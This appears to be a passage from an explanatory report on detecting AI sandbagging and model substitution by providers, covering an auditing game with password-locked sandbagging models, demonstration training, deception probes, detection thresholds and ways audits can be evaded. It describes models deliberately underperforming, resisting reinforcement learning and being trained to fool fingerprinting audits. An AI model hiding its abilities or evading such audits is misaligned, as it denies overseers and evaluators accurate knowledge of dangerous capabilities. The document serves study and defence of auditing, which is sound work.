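The most successful method in the game was training on one correct demonstration. The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem from the test, and then tested the suspect model again. This fully restored the sandbagging models' hidden ability in every case the researchers tried during or after the game.

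A single example can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, but it can be enough to stop a model that already has the knowledge from answering like a weaker one. The large gains on several tasks convinced the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging.

But training on a demonstration can also help an honest model, for instance by showing it a useful approach to the problem. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and so did the trusted reference on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

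The blue team also tested each model at several points during training and kept the biggest improvement. This is a sensible way to recover hidden ability, but picking the best of several results exaggerates the gains of honest models too.

The size of the gain from training also doesn't show how much ability a model was hiding. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a hacking puzzle and its score rose by about 35 points, although the password that switched off its sandbagging had raised the score by only 13. The blue team ran out of time to try this during the game. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the puzzles and lowered its estimate. A model that sandbags on one subject can pass this kind of check if the training covers only subjects on which it doesn't sandbag.

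For a developer, removing sandbagging may matter more than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend investigating training on demonstrations before tests of dangerous abilities, since restoring an honest model's full performance is also useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

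Training on demonstrations also has practical limits. Open-ended research tasks may have no correct answer to demonstrate, and copying another model's reasoning could disrupt the suspect model's own. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations because it rewards a model's own successful attempts. But Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could keep their abilities hidden.

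### How far the game's results apply

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons, which might adapt to resist training. Much of the evidence on elicitation has the same weakness, since password-locked models are the usual way to test it, according to a November 2026 review by Niyigaba and colleagues.

Other features of the game may have made the sandbaggers unrealistically hard to catch. The red team trained them to underperform without having to reason about it, whereas a real sandbagging model might have to work out when and how to fail, and so leave evidence in its reasoning. In their commentary, Taylor and Bloom suggest that the models probably didn't know they were sandbagging, so questioning them was unlikely to produce a confession.

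The researchers also point out that a password-locked model isn't fundamentally different from an honest model that nobody has prompted well. Both do better under some other condition. The researchers could have trained the benign models to their full ability before the game, which would have made large gains more informative. But real models haven't been trained that way, so similar false positives would probably occur in practice.

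Both sandbaggers were built on Llama 3.3 70B, and all the tasks had answers that were easy to check. The study had only one final blue team, and some methods looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

### Stricter thresholds leave more room to hide

The coin example shows how much substitution can go undetected under a stricter threshold. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 answers and knows the genuine model's rate of "heads" exactly. The table shows the largest share of requests that the substitute could answer with at most a 20% chance of an alarm.

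| False positive rate | Largest share for the substitute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 1 in 1.7 million | 29% |

The last row uses the rate that would limit hourly tests of 189 endpoints to one false alarm a year. An auditor could reduce all these shares to about a third of their present values by collecting ten times as many answers.

If the auditor has to accept anything from 60% to 80% "heads" to allow for legitimate differences in settings, a provider could send half its requests to the substitute and stay within the range. Collecting more data can't prevent this. The auditor would need other prompts, or an agreement with the provider that allows fewer settings.

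The same conflict arises in sandbagging tests. If the blue team had flagged every model that gained 10 points after training, it would have flagged Baobab and the trusted reference. A higher threshold would spare them but could miss a model hiding only 10 points of ability, the minimum that counted as sandbagging in the game. A model can also avoid the pattern a test looks for. Person-fit, for example, missed most runs in which a model was extra cautious about every request.

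### What works in the auditor's favour

A provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor will ask, which makes evasion harder. Cai and colleagues found that tests with well-known questions are easy to defeat, since a provider can treat those questions differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their test for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. If a provider can't tell an audit from its customers' requests, it has to treat both the same way, so the audit measures what customers receive.

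The most sensitive tests are hard to keep secret, however, because few customers send the single letter "x" or repeatedly ask for random digits. An auditor also can't safely reuse prompts after publishing them to let others check a result, so it is better to publish them after the audit and use new ones next time.

Secret prompts don't help against random dilution, which doesn't depend on recognising the audit. They offer limited protection against sandbagging, because a model could deliberately fail any question about a dangerous subject, however it is worded.

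An auditor can get more evidence by using several channels, because the divergences of independent channels add up, just like those of independent responses. If five channels each contributed 0.02 nats over an audit, the total would be 0.1 and the ceiling on power would rise from 15% to 27%. Wording, formatting and answer length all come from the same text, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

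An evader may also overlook a signal that could expose it. Cacioli suggests that an unusual pattern of answer letters could reveal a model that had imitated a weaker model's score, but adds that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate the weaker model's answer pattern too. A provider can also withhold some evidence, such as log probabilities, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software alone.

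Adding channels also gives honest models more ways to appear suspicious. The blue team had transcripts, prompts and probes, and still flagged every benign model. The deception probes did provide one useful signal, with consistently high readings for Cedar across many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust the probes because the benign models' odd habits had also set them off. An additional channel is most useful if the auditor has already measured how it behaves on a wide range of honest models.

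Matching the expected behaviour on every channel can be expensive, which is an obstacle for a provider trying to save money. A substitute that answers 5% of requests can save at most 5% of the cost of running the model. Replacing more requests saves more but is easier to detect, unless the provider trains the substitute to imitate the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that such training can fool fingerprinting audits. The training also costs money, although a provider with enough customers might recover that cost.

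A substitute would do customers little harm if it matched the genuine model on everything they asked. But a cheaper model that matches on ordinary prompts may still fail on difficult questions that an audit rarely includes. The auditor should therefore test some hard questions too, even if they reveal less about style.

The cost of evading detection is less of a deterrent when the motive isn't to save money. An attacker may need a backdoor to work only once, so the backdoor can leave nearly all responses unchanged. Someone who trains a model to sandbag may consider the expense worthwhile if sandbagging leads to weaker safeguards.

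A model acting alone would have a harder task than the red team, which had access to Cedar's weights and trained it using many examples from a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues think current models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without such training, though they give no strong assurance. A developer that wanted to deceive an outside tester could do this training. It could also refuse to let the tester train the model, and the AI Security Institute notes that outside testers often lack the access the most promising methods require.
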